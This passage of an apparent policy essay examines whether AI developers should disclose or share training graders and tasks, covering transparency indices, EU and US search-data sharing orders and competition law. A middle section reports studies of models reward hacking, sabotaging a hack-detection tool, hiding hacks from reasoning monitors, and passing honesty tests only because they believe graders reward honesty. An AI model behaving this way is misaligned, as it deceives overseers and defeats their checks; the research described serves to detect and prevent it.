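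The model also applies to mergers like SpaceX's with Cursor. If the developer and its customer merge, the fee between them disappears, but in the basic version the merged company can't use the rival's AI model. At a k of 0.10, first-period use doubles to 6.25, while second-period use falls from 14.1 to 10.2. Keeping rivals' AI models available, as Cursor has done with OpenAI's, avoids some of that loss.

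Xu and colleagues' economic model applies only partly to graders. A developer might release environments or testing tools to help customers adapt its AI model, and the same trade-off would apply. But Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the underlying AI models fixed, whereas a rival could use a released grader to train a better one. Graders are therefore riskier to release than the economic model implies, and developers should be more willing to release weights or tools than graders.

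Developers' behaviour so far is consistent with this. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025 but kept its best models closed. Korinek and Vipra think Meta gave away its first Llama model because it was behind, had no other way to matter in the market, and earned its money from advertising. In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark without downloadable weights, and by August it had become competitive with the leaders. Mozilla found that even developers that release weights rarely describe their training data in full.

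## What does secrecy about graders cost and protect in AI safety?

Graders matter for safety because a model that learns unintended behavior from a flawed grader can repeat it on tasks the grader never scored. Since November 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published evidence of such problems in their own training. Outsiders could have found some of this evidence themselves, but not most of it.

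### How a flawed reward changes a model

Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, tested whether a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaves elsewhere. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat, such as ending a program early with an exit code that the test software treats as success. They then trained the model on coding environments from Anthropic's own pipeline that they knew were vulnerable to these tricks.

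Once the model learned to cheat, it misbehaved more on every measure the researchers used. When they asked it to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, in about half of its answers it reasoned about hiding its real aims. Nothing in the training had rewarded either behaviour. Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

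Telling the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in that setting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model cheated just as much. The researchers think that without this permission, a model comes to associate cheating with other kinds of bad conduct. They chose exploitable environments and taught the model how to exploit them, so the study shows that such misbehaviour can occur but doesn't measure how often it does.

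In a small training run, Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning, because the grader that penalized shortcuts could see it. According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs in the solutions, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 = 4.1).

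Anyone monitoring this run by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, although it is only one pair of runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

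### Measuring whether a model works for its grader

A model may also learn to work out what its grader wants and do that. This is hard to detect, because such a model behaves just like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards the right things. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate the two. They trained two copies of a model on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward a certain coding style and that the developer's leadership prefers the opposite style. The other copy read the reverse. The measure is:

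grader gap = (use of the style when the grader wants it) − (use of the style when the developer wants it)

If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points, so the model tends to follow the grader's preference. A model whose preference was for the style itself would use it equally often in both cases, and its gap would be zero.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. The gap rose from the early versions to the late ones. It stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the developer. To check the measure, they tested a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to reward hack. Its gap on one coding style was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model.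 The same kind of training changed the gap much less in Kimi K2.5, but Redwood also thought that model had learned the hacking less deeply.

Whether the late version of o3 was honest also depended heavily on what it believed graders reward. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. In another, it faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The early version behaved much the same whatever it believed about graders. These results come from one training run, and safety training might reduce the effect, but they suggest that a model can pass an honesty test because it thinks someone is grading honesty.

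### What outsiders could have found

Outsiders could have established the general point of Anthropic's study. Redwood trained its reward hackers from open-weight models, and anyone can build environments with loopholes. But outsiders couldn't have known that a leading developer's real environments had the same weaknesses. They also couldn't have known whether the developer uses the remedy, because the permission to cheat appears only in the training prompts, which customers never see.

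Outsiders could not have found Google's accident because the run wasn't part of any production model they could test. Even testing a released model could show them only that it rarely mentions shortcuts, not why. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test for it didn't exist yet. Outsiders have since measured the ability, but without training records they can only guess where it came from.

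The o3 study needed versions of the model that OpenAI never released. Six of its eight authors work at Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, so outsiders did much of the work once OpenAI gave them access. They didn't need OpenAI's graders because the graders in their documents were fictional. For this kind of research, sharing a few checkpoints (saved versions of the model) would have helped more than publishing every grader.

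### What developers disclose now

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the broadest survey of disclosure, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which replaced many indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored lower than the year before, and some companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed earlier.

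None of the 100 indicators covers graders, so a developer could score 100 without saying how often its graders are wrong. The two closest indicators cover which capabilities or tasks a developer optimised for after pre-training, and the objective of each training stage. The second requires little detail. According to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, which gives the reasons for Google's score, Google got the point by saying that it used supervised training and reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback to align the model with its policies and give it other abilities.

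Developers' reports are similarly brief about training. In the card for Grok 4 Fast, xAI (2025) described the tasks it used after pre-training as "various tasks and tool use", along with examples of correct refusals. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has more than 90 pages, with about one on model training. Reports can also come late or not at all. Stanford HAI notes that Google was slow to publish a card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, and that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

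The reports contain much more about how models behave in tests. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of published findings, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of a set of coding problems with no honest solution, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. When the models were instructed not to cheat, the rates were 20.0% and 37.5%. These tests are separate from the training environments. Højmark and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about the tests, because a model that adjusts its behavior to satisfy graders may also do so for the grader of a safety test.

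Some reports do include evidence from training itself. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, reviews the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues relay two findings from later cards. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Fable 5 increasingly kept track of whether its environment could be exploited for reward, and this sometimes affected its behaviour.

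These are the most useful disclosures so far, but readers have to accept them on trust. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a review of cards from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, concludes that readers get a summary of the company's judgement with "only partial traceability to the decision record".

### Testing the case for secrecy

Google told the index's researchers that detailed information about training data would give attackers a roadmap. Someone who knows which sources a developer uses can plant misleading material in them. This risk is real for tasks built from public code, since an attacker could submit a subtly wrong test to the right project. The risk is smaller for graders that a developer or vendor writes in private, and there is hardly any in publishing a count of faulty graders. Google also gave commercial reasons, which may be good reasons for a company to stay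 quiet but aren't about safety. It said that computing figures could reveal trade secrets, and that disclosing a model's cost could expose the company's plans to competitors.

A stronger safety argument for secrecy is that a published grader will end up in future models' training data. Højmark and colleagues provide some support for this, since training on text about what graders reward was enough to change their models' behavior. Anthropic's researchers similarly used documents to teach a model how to cheat. But both groups used large sets of documents written for the purpose, and a few web pages among trillions of words should have a much weaker effect.

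Secrecy also does little to hide a grader from the model being trained, because the model learns about the grader from thousands of scores. Cursor's model found an answer in a leftover cache file without anyone telling it to look there. The case for secrecy is much stronger for graders used in safety tests. If a model has learned what an honesty test rewards, it can pass the test without being honest, and the developer loses the main way of noticing the dishonesty.

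Developers can reduce leaks into training data by putting a canary string, a unique run of characters, in each published file and filtering out any document that contains it. This works only if every developer filters. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlap with its tests, so outsiders can't check for leaks.

Some tasks teach a model to break into computers, and similar tasks in biology could teach it to make pathogens. Anyone trying to build a harmful model from open weights could use a collection of these tasks. The grader for a hacking task may be harmless on its own because it only checks whether the attack worked, but a biology rubric lists what a correct answer must contain, which is most of the answer. However, this argument for secrecy covers only a small part of a typical pipeline. Barber and Denain describe office tasks such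 as filing expense reports and building pivot tables, which are not dangerous skills.

Releasing graders would help rivals build more capable models, which could push leaders to move faster and test less. But a rival with bad graders may produce a model that cheats and, judging by Anthropic's study, misbehaves in other ways too. If the rival releases the model's weights, nobody can recall them. Better graders would make a rival's model both more capable and less likely to cheat, and it isn't obvious which effect matters more.

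The three arguments apply very unevenly to the different things a developer could disclose:

| Material | Gaming and leaks | Dangerous skills | Speeding up rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders | Strong for safety tests, moderate for training | Strong where a rubric contains a dangerous answer | Strong |
| Task collections | Strong for tests, moderate for training | Strong for hacking and biology, weak for most office work | Strong |
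| Summary statistics | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Incident reports | Moderate if they describe a trick that still works | Usually weak | Weak to moderate |

Google's report of its accident warns other developers about a mistake they could easily make, and it reveals almost nothing about how Google builds its tasks. Some incidents are more sensitive. A precise account of how a model escaped its monitors could help another model do the same, so a developer might want to fix the problem before describing it, or leave out the details.

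Safety concerns give developers only weak reasons to withhold summary statistics about their graders, yet few publish any. Building a robust grader takes many rounds of checking, so developers and vendors presumably have records of the faults they found. Embarrassment and lack of demand may be better explanations than safety for why so few statistics are published.

### Who gets to see what

Developers can also show sensitive material to a few people without publishing it. The three findings give a rough test of what each kind of access would reveal:

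| Access | Anthropic's cheating model | Google's penalty on reasoning | o3 siding with its grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication of graders and tasks | Outsiders could repeat the training on an open-weight model | Little help, unless the release shows what the grader could see | Little help |
| Vetted researchers working with saved models and training logs | Could find it | Could find it | Found it |
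| Auditors inspecting graders and logs | Would probably find the loopholes, but might miss the wider misbehaviour | Could find it by checking the grader's inputs | Would have to run their own experiments |
| Aggregate reporting | Would show how often the model cheats | Could mislead | Would show it only if the developer ran the test |

Publishing tasks and their graders lets the most people check them. Yu and colleagues could find the faulty Django test only because SWE-bench Verified is public, and the Tmax terminal tasks improved after other researchers had screened them. But publication can't be undone, so it is a poor fit for dangerous tasks and for safety tests still in use. Retired training tasks are better candidates for publication because they have already lost much of their commercial value.

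The most informative result so far, the o3 study, came from vetted access. Developers already know how to vet people for sensitive work. For example, Google first offered Gemini 4 Argon to selected cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program, without the usual guardrails (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). That program covers a model, not graders, but showing a grader to a vetted researcher doesn't seem riskier than giving someone an unrestricted hacking tool.

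The weakness of vetted access is that the developer decides who gets in and what they study. OpenAI published the unflattering o3 result on its own research blog, but outsiders can't tell whether a developer has withheld less flattering ones. A researcher who depends on a company for access to its models also has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

An auditor, such as those that American developers have promised to hire under the White House Accord, would be better able to report bad news if the developer couldn't choose what to show. Inspecting a whole pipeline would be impractical, but the auditor could inspect a random sample. If 300 randomly chosen tasks contain no faulty grader, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the graders are faulty (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). If an expert needs two hours per task and charges $400 an hour, inspecting the sample costs $240,000.

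Sampling works less well for rare faults. If one task in a thousand has a loophole, a sample of 300 will miss all of them 74% of the time, while a model in training may find one and learn from it. Auditors would therefore also need the training logs to examine attempts with suspiciously high scores. They would also have to check how the graders were connected. Google's penalty may have looked sensible to anyone reading its text, because the fault was that the grader saw the model's reasoning.

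Aggregate reporting burdens developers least and protects their secrets best, but a single figure can be badly wrong. If Google had reported only how often hacking terms appeared in the model's reasoning, its accident would have looked like a 61% improvement. Anthropic's 5% figure for grader awareness also depends on how many cases the monitor catches. If it catches half, the true rate is about 10%. A useful report would include how the developer looked for hacking, how many attempts it checked and how many known cases its method missed. Without these details, a developer that looks harder for reward hacking will report more of it and appear less safe than one that barely looks.

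## Should developers be made to share graders and tasks?

No government appears to have ordered an AI developer to share its training tasks or graders. The closest precedent is in web search. On 16 July 2026 the EU told Google how it must share anonymised search data with rivals, including AI chatbots that search the web. Google has to start in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Google has had the underlying duty since March 2024 under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on very large platforms.

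### What Google has to share

Google first tried to meet this duty with a dataset that hardly anyone bought. The Commission has now replaced the dataset's original terms, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*.

| Term | Google's dataset from 2024 | The Commission's order |
|---|---|---|
| Rare searches | Kept only if at least 30 signed-in users typed exactly the same text within 13 months | Removed if they contain a word or name that fewer than 50 users searched for in a year |
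| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | At least seven days |
| Location | Country | Region, if at least 1,000 users share the same region, device type and language |
| Length of access | Up to three years | Up to five years |
| AI chatbots | Excluded | Included if they offer web search |

Under the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a recipient of Google's data must have offered search in the EU for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. It also needs at least 50,000 average monthly users in the EU. An independent auditor must approve its safeguards before it gets the data, then check them at least once a year. Google can reject companies that are under EU sanctions or controlled by a country posing serious security risks. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* objects that the financial conditions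 shut out capable newcomers with little money, and that governments, not Google, should judge foreign control.

Recipients get the text of searches, the results Google showed, their order, and what users clicked. They don't get Google's algorithm or anyone's search history. They may use the data only to improve search, so even this precedent doesn't let a chatbot company train a general-purpose model on it, though the company can use it to find better web pages.

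The order lets Google charge for preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a return no higher than its cost of capital. Google wanted a price based on the data's value. The order allows an extra margin only in exceptional cases, for instance if Google shows that its own use of the data doesn't cover the cost of collecting them.

### The dispute over rare searches

The main dispute is about rare searches, which are the most useful to a small search engine and the hardest to anonymise. Google says that 15% of the searches it receives each day are new. Its 2024 dataset left out more than 99% of distinct searches and 42% of total search volume, according to slides from the Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026). Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* uses the example "best climbing gym Vienna 2026". Google's method might discard this search because few people type those exact words,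 while the Commission's method keeps it because each part is common on its own.

A combination of common words can be unique to one person even if each part passes the check, so the order also requires Google to remove user names, exact times and unusually long searches. Google can link at most three successive searches by the same user.

Google objects in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that the order would expose private searches without adequate anonymisation or users' consent, and could reveal trade secrets and endanger national security. One of its scientists had told the Commission that a Google team re-identified users in less than two hours, according to The Next Web's *Google's top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU*.

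That test used the April draft of the rules. Desfontaines, the privacy engineer who helped the Commission write them, argues in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors* that the technical steps only have to reduce the risk to a low level, because contracts and audits deal with the rest. He also says that Google ignored those contracts and put more effort into the attack than any recipient realistically would, according to PPC Land's *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals*. But he accepted some of Google's findings, and the final rules use larger regions and raise the minimum group from 50 users to 1,000. The Commission paid Desfontaines, so he isn't neutral. Google's concern wasn't purely self-interested either, since Brave, a rival search provider, also thought the draft failed to protect users, according to TechRadar's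 *Google is not collaborative and not in the spirit of complying*.

Google appealed to the EU's General Court on 29 September. It also asked the court to suspend the order, according to *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (The News International, 2026). An appeal alone doesn't suspend an order. Google risks a fine of up to 10% of its global annual revenue if it fails to comply, according to *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026).

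The threat of a fine may be necessary because Google has no reason to cooperate at the price it would receive. Wolters Kluwer points out that a patent owner usually wants more licensees and is tempted to overcharge them. Google, however, would earn almost nothing from sharing its data and would help its rivals, so it is tempted to delay or to make the data less useful. An AI developer forced to share its graders at cost would face the same temptation, and outsiders would find it much harder to spot a degraded grader than a search missing from the data.

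### The American search case

In the United States, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, largely through contracts that made it the default search engine. In September 2025 he refused to break the company up but ordered it to share parts of its search index and some user data with qualified competitors for six years. Google must also supply them with search results and search ads. In an opinion of 5 December 2025, the court described these remedies as a way to "pry open" the markets that Google's violations had closed (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). A technical committee advises on details such as how often Google must supply data and which competitors qualify.

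Google has appealed. Its central argument is that the court punished it for building a better product, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Officially Appeals Search Monopoly Ruling*. In May 2026 Mehta declined to pause the sharing rules because sharing was still months away, according to MLex (2026). The government must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask again for a pause. The government has also appealed, seeking to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

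### The general law on refusing to deal

Neither precedent covers a developer that simply keeps its graders private. The European duty applies only to designated search engines, and the American order followed a finding that Google had broken the law in another way. Anyone demanding access to graders would have to rely on general refusal-to-deal law, which usually lets a company choose whom it supplies.

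The leading EU case is *Bronner* (1998), in which a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant company has to share such an asset only if:

- the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking for access
- there is no objective justification for it
- the asset is indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute

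The small newspaper could sell through shops and deliver by post. To prove that the rival's delivery network was indispensable, it would have had to show that a second network wasn't viable even for newspapers with a circulation like the rival's, not just that its own circulation was too low to support one. For intellectual property, the court added in *IMS Health* (2004) that the refusal must prevent a new product that customers want.

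The Court of Justice relaxed the indispensability test in a 2025 case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps in cars. If a company built a platform for outsiders to use, refusing a rival access can be illegal even when the rival could survive without it. The ruling might matter if a developer opened its training environments to other companies and then excluded a competitor. It wouldn't help anyone who wanted graders that the developer had built only for itself.

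American law sets a stricter test for forced sharing. The main case in which a plaintiff won is *Aspen Skiing* (1985), where a ski company ended a profitable joint pass with a smaller competitor and refused to sell it tickets even at full price. In *Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court put that case at or near the limit of liability. The court warned that forced sharing can discourage investment, turns judges into "central planners", and may make collusion easier by requiring competitors to negotiate.

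Graders would probably fail both tests. A claimant would first have to show that the developer is dominant, which is difficult when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep overtaking one another. The claimant would then have to show that it can't get substitutes, but vendors sell tasks to several developers, some task collections are public, and open-weight developers stay within months of the leaders without the leaders' pipelines. Under *Bronner*, the question would be whether a company of about the developer's size could build its own graders, and companies such as Meta clearly can.

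A claimant would have a better case against exclusive contracts. If a dominant developer had signed such contracts with most of the good vendors, a court could find them illegal and then order the developer to share some tasks as a remedy. That would be closer to the American search case than a demand for access to graders the developer had built itself.

### How sharing changes competition

Even where the law allows compulsory sharing, customers don't always benefit. Hagiu and Wright point out that sharing data makes an entrant a stronger competitor later, but that an entrant that expects to get the data anyway has less reason to win customers now.

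In the earlier example, an entrant with no data but a $1 advantage in other respects faces an incumbent whose learning is worth $10. The entrant's $4.59 discount, which the incumbent has to match, gives customers $5.59 of value each period.

Suppose a regulator announces that the entrant will get all the incumbent's data next period. The entrant stops offering the discount, so today's customers get only $1. From the next period on, both products have the full $10 of learning. The entrant wins customers by beating what the incumbent offers when it prices at cost, so customers get $10. Today's customers lose $4.59 each, and later ones gain $4.41 per period. At a discount factor of 0.9, the net gain is worth $35.10.

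The result changes if the data take seven periods to arrive. The entrant still has no reason to offer discounts, because it wouldn't be ahead long enough to recover its early losses. Customers lose $4.59 in each of the seven periods before they gain anything, and end up with a net loss of $2.85.

Sharing therefore helps customers most when it comes soon, or when the entrant is so far behind that it wasn't offering discounts. It is most likely to hurt them when the entrant is already competing hard and access is years away. Frontier AI looks more like the second case, since Meta and the Chinese open-weight developers already charge low prices. But they have other reasons to do so, such as earning revenue, and would probably keep competing even if they expected to receive a leader's data.

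### Why graders differ from search logs

The example also assumes that data are a free by-product of sales. That is close to true of search logs, which Google would keep collecting even if it had to share them, because it needs them to run its own search engine. But a developer has to decide to spend money on each new grader, and it may spend less if it has to share the grader with rivals.

The European price formula shows the problem. A collection of 100,000 tasks at $2,000 each costs $200 million to commission but very little to copy. If the owner could charge only for copying, it would bear nearly all of the $200 million while its rivals got the same tasks almost free. Each developer would then do better by waiting for another to build the tasks. If six developers split the full cost, each would pay about $33 million, but a regulator would have to decide which failed tasks and staff costs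 to include. The owner would also lose any lead the tasks had given it.

Shared tasks may also be out of date. The Commission opened its proceedings in January 2026, a year before Google has to start sharing. At the expiry rate guessed earlier, about half of a collection of tasks would become obsolete during that year. Google has to keep supplying new data. A similar rule for tasks would avoid the problem, but it would discourage investment more.

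A grader may not be much use on its own. The tests for the Django task are useless without the right version of the code and software, and a rubric can give different scores when a different model is the judge. The recipient would also need to know which loopholes earlier models had found. An order to share graders would have to cover environments, settings and staff knowledge, and regulators have struggled to enforce simpler orders. In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to disclose technical information to rivals. Four years later, it fined the company €899 million for charging unreasonable prices for that information. A court later cut the fine to €860 million.

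Users' feedback on AI products is the closest equivalent to search logs, because developers collect it while serving customers. A duty to share it would discourage investment less. But the Commission's privacy method wouldn't work for it. The order removes English searches longer than a limit of between 50 and 75 characters, while a typical request in Cursor's benchmark of real coding sessions is 390 characters long. Coding requests may also contain a customer's private code. And a rival may learn little about its own model from reactions to another developer's.

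A task generator would help rivals more than any other shared asset because it keeps producing new tasks. It is also the asset most like the algorithm that the Commission let Google keep. Sharing it would reveal how the leader builds its tasks. Public generators already work well for coding and simple computer use.

### The case for and against a duty to share

Supporters of search-data sharing, including the Knight-Georgetown Institute in its *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026), argue that it lowers barriers that come from scale. For AI, this argument is strongest for user feedback, which a rival can't buy from a vendor. Supporters could add that sharing keeps developers from paying for the same work several times, and that better graders would make rivals' models less likely to cheat.

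Opponents can point to security as well as investment. Nick Fox, a senior Google executive whom Schwartz quotes, warns that once data leave Google's data centres, hackers can attack them elsewhere. If each holder had a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one breach would rise from 2% with one holder to about 18% with ten. A breach would be especially dangerous if it exposed tasks that teach hacking or biology. Shared graders would also spread their faults. A loophole in one developer's grader may now affect only that developer's models, but if everyone trained with the same grader, every model could learn to exploit it.

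Politics would also narrow the benefits. The Trump administration lobbied hard against the search order, according to *EU order for Google search data draws concerns technical and political* (Hirst, 2026). It would presumably resist a European demand for American companies' graders too. Chinese developers, who include some of those closest behind the leaders, might not qualify under eligibility rules like the Commission's.

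A general duty to share graders and tasks doesn't seem justified, because substitutes are available and followers are only months behind. Such a duty could discourage investment and increase competition, but both effects are uncertain. Narrower duties avoid some of the drawbacks.

### Narrower ways to require access

A compulsory licence could be limited to assets that a regulator or court has found indispensable. The licence fee should then include a share of the cost of creating the tasks, unlike the fee for search data. This would preserve more of the incentive to invest, but each case could take years. The search order's limits on use would also have to change, because a ban on training general-purpose models, though sensible for search data, would defeat the purpose of licensing graders to a competing AI developer.

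Delayed release would be simpler. If developers had to publish tasks after two years, most of the tasks would be obsolete for the leader. At the same expiry rate, about 38% would still be useful to a rival six months behind. The delay protects investment because close rivals gain so little from the released tasks. Universities, small developers and safety researchers would benefit more, since they often work with weaker models.

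A third possibility is to let rivals submit their models' attempts and get back scores, without giving them copies of the graders. *Beyond Privacy Friction* proposes something similar for search data, arguing that rivals can have access without unrestricted possession. But training on 100,000 tasks with 64 attempts per task would require 6.4 million scores, and the owner could slow a rival down by responding late. The owner would also see what the rival's model can do, and the rival could use the scores to train an imitation of the grader. This arrangement would be more practical for occasional testing than for training.

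A rule could also require developers to share only safety-relevant material, excluding honesty tests that a model could learn to pass. The best candidates are records of the loopholes models have found and the methods developers used to detect them. Other developers could then check their own environments for similar loopholes before training a model that learns to exploit them.

This narrower duty would still hurt leading developers commercially, because it would help rivals close loopholes, and knowing how to do that may be the most valuable part of a leader's pipeline. A regulator could reduce that harm by requiring prompt disclosure only of loopholes that affect widely used software or public tasks, and allowing a delay for the rest. It could also use audits and restricted computing environments, as the search order does, for details too sensitive to publish.

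## What could governments do short of compulsory sharing?

Governments can reduce the advantages of private graders without making developers hand them over. They can pay for public graders, regulate contracts and mergers, or require inspections. Rivals need tasks and graders that work well, while safety researchers studying reward hacking may learn more from training logs, saved versions of a model and graders with known faults.

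### Paying for public tasks and graders

Korinek and Vipra argue that the efficient price of an existing model is zero, because models are non-rival. Tasks are also non-rival, but a vendor can't recover the cost of tasks it gives away, so someone else has to pay for them.

Existing public programmes mostly pay for computing or whole models. The EU's AI Factories, which Xu and colleagues cite as an example of a subsidy, support access to computing. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, which makes the open Olmo models. Britain's AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, a program for testing models. None of the three focuses on graders for training.

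The cost of a public collection of tasks depends on the kind of task and how quickly the tasks become too easy for new models. The table uses the prices and guessed expiry rates from earlier sections.

| Kind of task | Price per task | First 100,000 tasks | Yearly renewal if 15% expire each quarter | Yearly renewal if 29% expire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, for coding or computer use | $8 | $0.8 million | $0.5 million | $0.9 million |
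| Commissioned, low price | $200 | $20 million | $12 million | $23 million |
| Commissioned, high price | $2,000 | $200 million | $120 million | $232 million |

The National Science Foundation's share of the Allen Institute award was $75 million. That would buy 37,500 tasks at the high price of $2,000 each, but about half of them would become too easy for a leading model within a year. Tasks become too easy only because models improve, so a safety researcher who keeps using the same small model can keep using the same tasks. A collection for research therefore needs far less renewal than one meant to help rivals keep up.

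Public funding would probably help competition most in fields such as law, tax and medicine, where generators are weakest and experts have to check the answers. Tax authorities and courts also hold many cases with known outcomes that could be made into tasks, but they would have to remove personal details first.

In coding, governments may get better value from repairing existing public tasks than from buying new ones. The automated process described earlier cost $3.60 for 11 tasks. Even at $3.60 per task, running it on all 95,600 tasks in the three public collections counted earlier would cost about $344,000. Many repairs would fail, but the cost is low enough to justify trying. Keeping the faulty versions as well would give safety researchers a collection of real loopholes.

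Subsidising customers' use of AI models is riskier. In the economic model by Xu and colleagues, a small subsidy can benefit developers, the application company and consumers. But if the developer would otherwise have charged a low fee to keep its customer, the subsidy can lead it to restrict openness and raise the fee by more than the subsidy. The customer then pays more, and welfare falls even before counting the cost of the subsidy. Public tasks avoid this problem because they are free to use.

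### Exclusive contracts

A government could ban exclusive contracts with data vendors or limit how long they last. Existing law probably allows most of these contracts. In its 2001 decision against Microsoft, a US appeals court said that exclusive deals must usually cover roughly 40% to 50% of a market to violate the main law on anticompetitive agreements. EU rules generally exempt such contracts if neither the buyer nor the seller has more than 30% of its market. Anthropic works with about a third of environment companies, but its share of total purchases could be higher or lower.

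A time limit on exclusive contracts would do less damage than a ban. If 15% of tasks expire each quarter, one year of exclusivity gives the buyer about half of the tasks' useful life. The vendor could then sell the tasks to companies further behind. A small start-up could still finance its first product with an exclusive contract, though the contract would bring in less.

Contracts that stop a vendor from working for anyone else deserve stricter treatment than exclusive rights to one set of tasks, because they deny rivals the vendor's staff and know-how. But developers could respond to limits on either by building more tasks themselves. That would leave rivals with fewer vendors to buy from, and safety researchers would gain nothing.

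### Mergers and partial purchases

Merger review could stop a developer from taking over an important vendor, but Meta's deal with Scale AI shows a gap. American law requires companies to report large purchases of voting shares before completing them. Meta's shares in Scale are non-voting, so Meta probably didn't have to report the purchase. The authorities can still investigate deals that companies don't have to report, but they may start late and with less information.

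A company can also avoid a formal purchase by hiring another company's staff and licensing its technology. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed Microsoft's deal with Inflection in 2024 and decided it counted as a merger, then cleared it because it didn't threaten competition. Other countries could also review deals like Nvidia's with Poolside as mergers.

A regulator can also allow a deal with conditions. When Google bought the flight-software company ITA in 2011, the US Justice Department required Google to keep licensing the software to rival travel sites and to set up firewalls around their confidential information. Similar conditions might have reassured Scale's other customers that Meta wouldn't see their orders, but they would have been hard to reconcile with Alexandr Wang's roles at both companies.

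Reviewing acquisitions also has a downside, because the prospect of being bought makes it easier for small start-ups that build training environments to raise money. It makes sense to review acquisitions of large vendors that serve several developers and leave most small deals alone.

### Terms that forbid building competitors

A government could stop AI companies from enforcing clauses that forbid customers to build competing models, at least when customers use a model to write tasks and grade attempts. This would mainly help large companies that obey the terms now and would do little for developers that already ignore them.

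EU software law offers a partial precedent. A software company can't use a contract to stop a lawful user from decompiling a program when that is necessary to make another program work with it. But the user can't use what they learn to write a substantially similar program. The EU's Data Act helps rivals less, because it gives people access to data from their connected devices but forbids them to use those data to develop a competing device.

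If rivals had a right to use a leader's model as a grader, they could train their own graders on its scores, so that right would be hard to separate from a right to distil the model. The leader could also respond by raising prices or keeping its best model for internal use, which would hurt ordinary customers. The US government is unlikely to make copying easier, given its accusations against Chinese developers.

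An exemption for safety research would be easier to justify. In 2024 a large group of researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith safety testing from account suspensions and lawsuits. A law could grant that protection without allowing anyone to train a competing model. The exemption would help researchers test released models but wouldn't give them access to private graders or training logs.

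### Common formats for tasks

Developers' training systems may need the same task in different formats. If 35 environment companies each wanted to sell one product to six developers with different systems, they would need 210 adaptations. With a common format, each company and each developer would adapt once, for 41 adaptations in total.

The industry is already moving toward common task formats. Anthropic requires most of its vendors to use a specific format, and in October 2025 Meta and the model-hosting company Hugging Face launched an open standard called OpenEnv. Governments could support this shift cheaply by requiring an open format for every task they pay for.

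A common format makes it easier for a vendor to serve a second customer, but an exclusive contract can still prevent the sale. Besides the prompt and the tests, the format has to record details such as the exact judge model and settings for any rubric. As with shared graders, a loophole in shared test software could affect every developer that uses it.

Safety researchers would also benefit, because an auditor could use the same tools to run tasks from several developers and compare how often each grader accepts a wrong answer. The developers would have to let the auditor see the tasks.

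### The White House Accord's auditors

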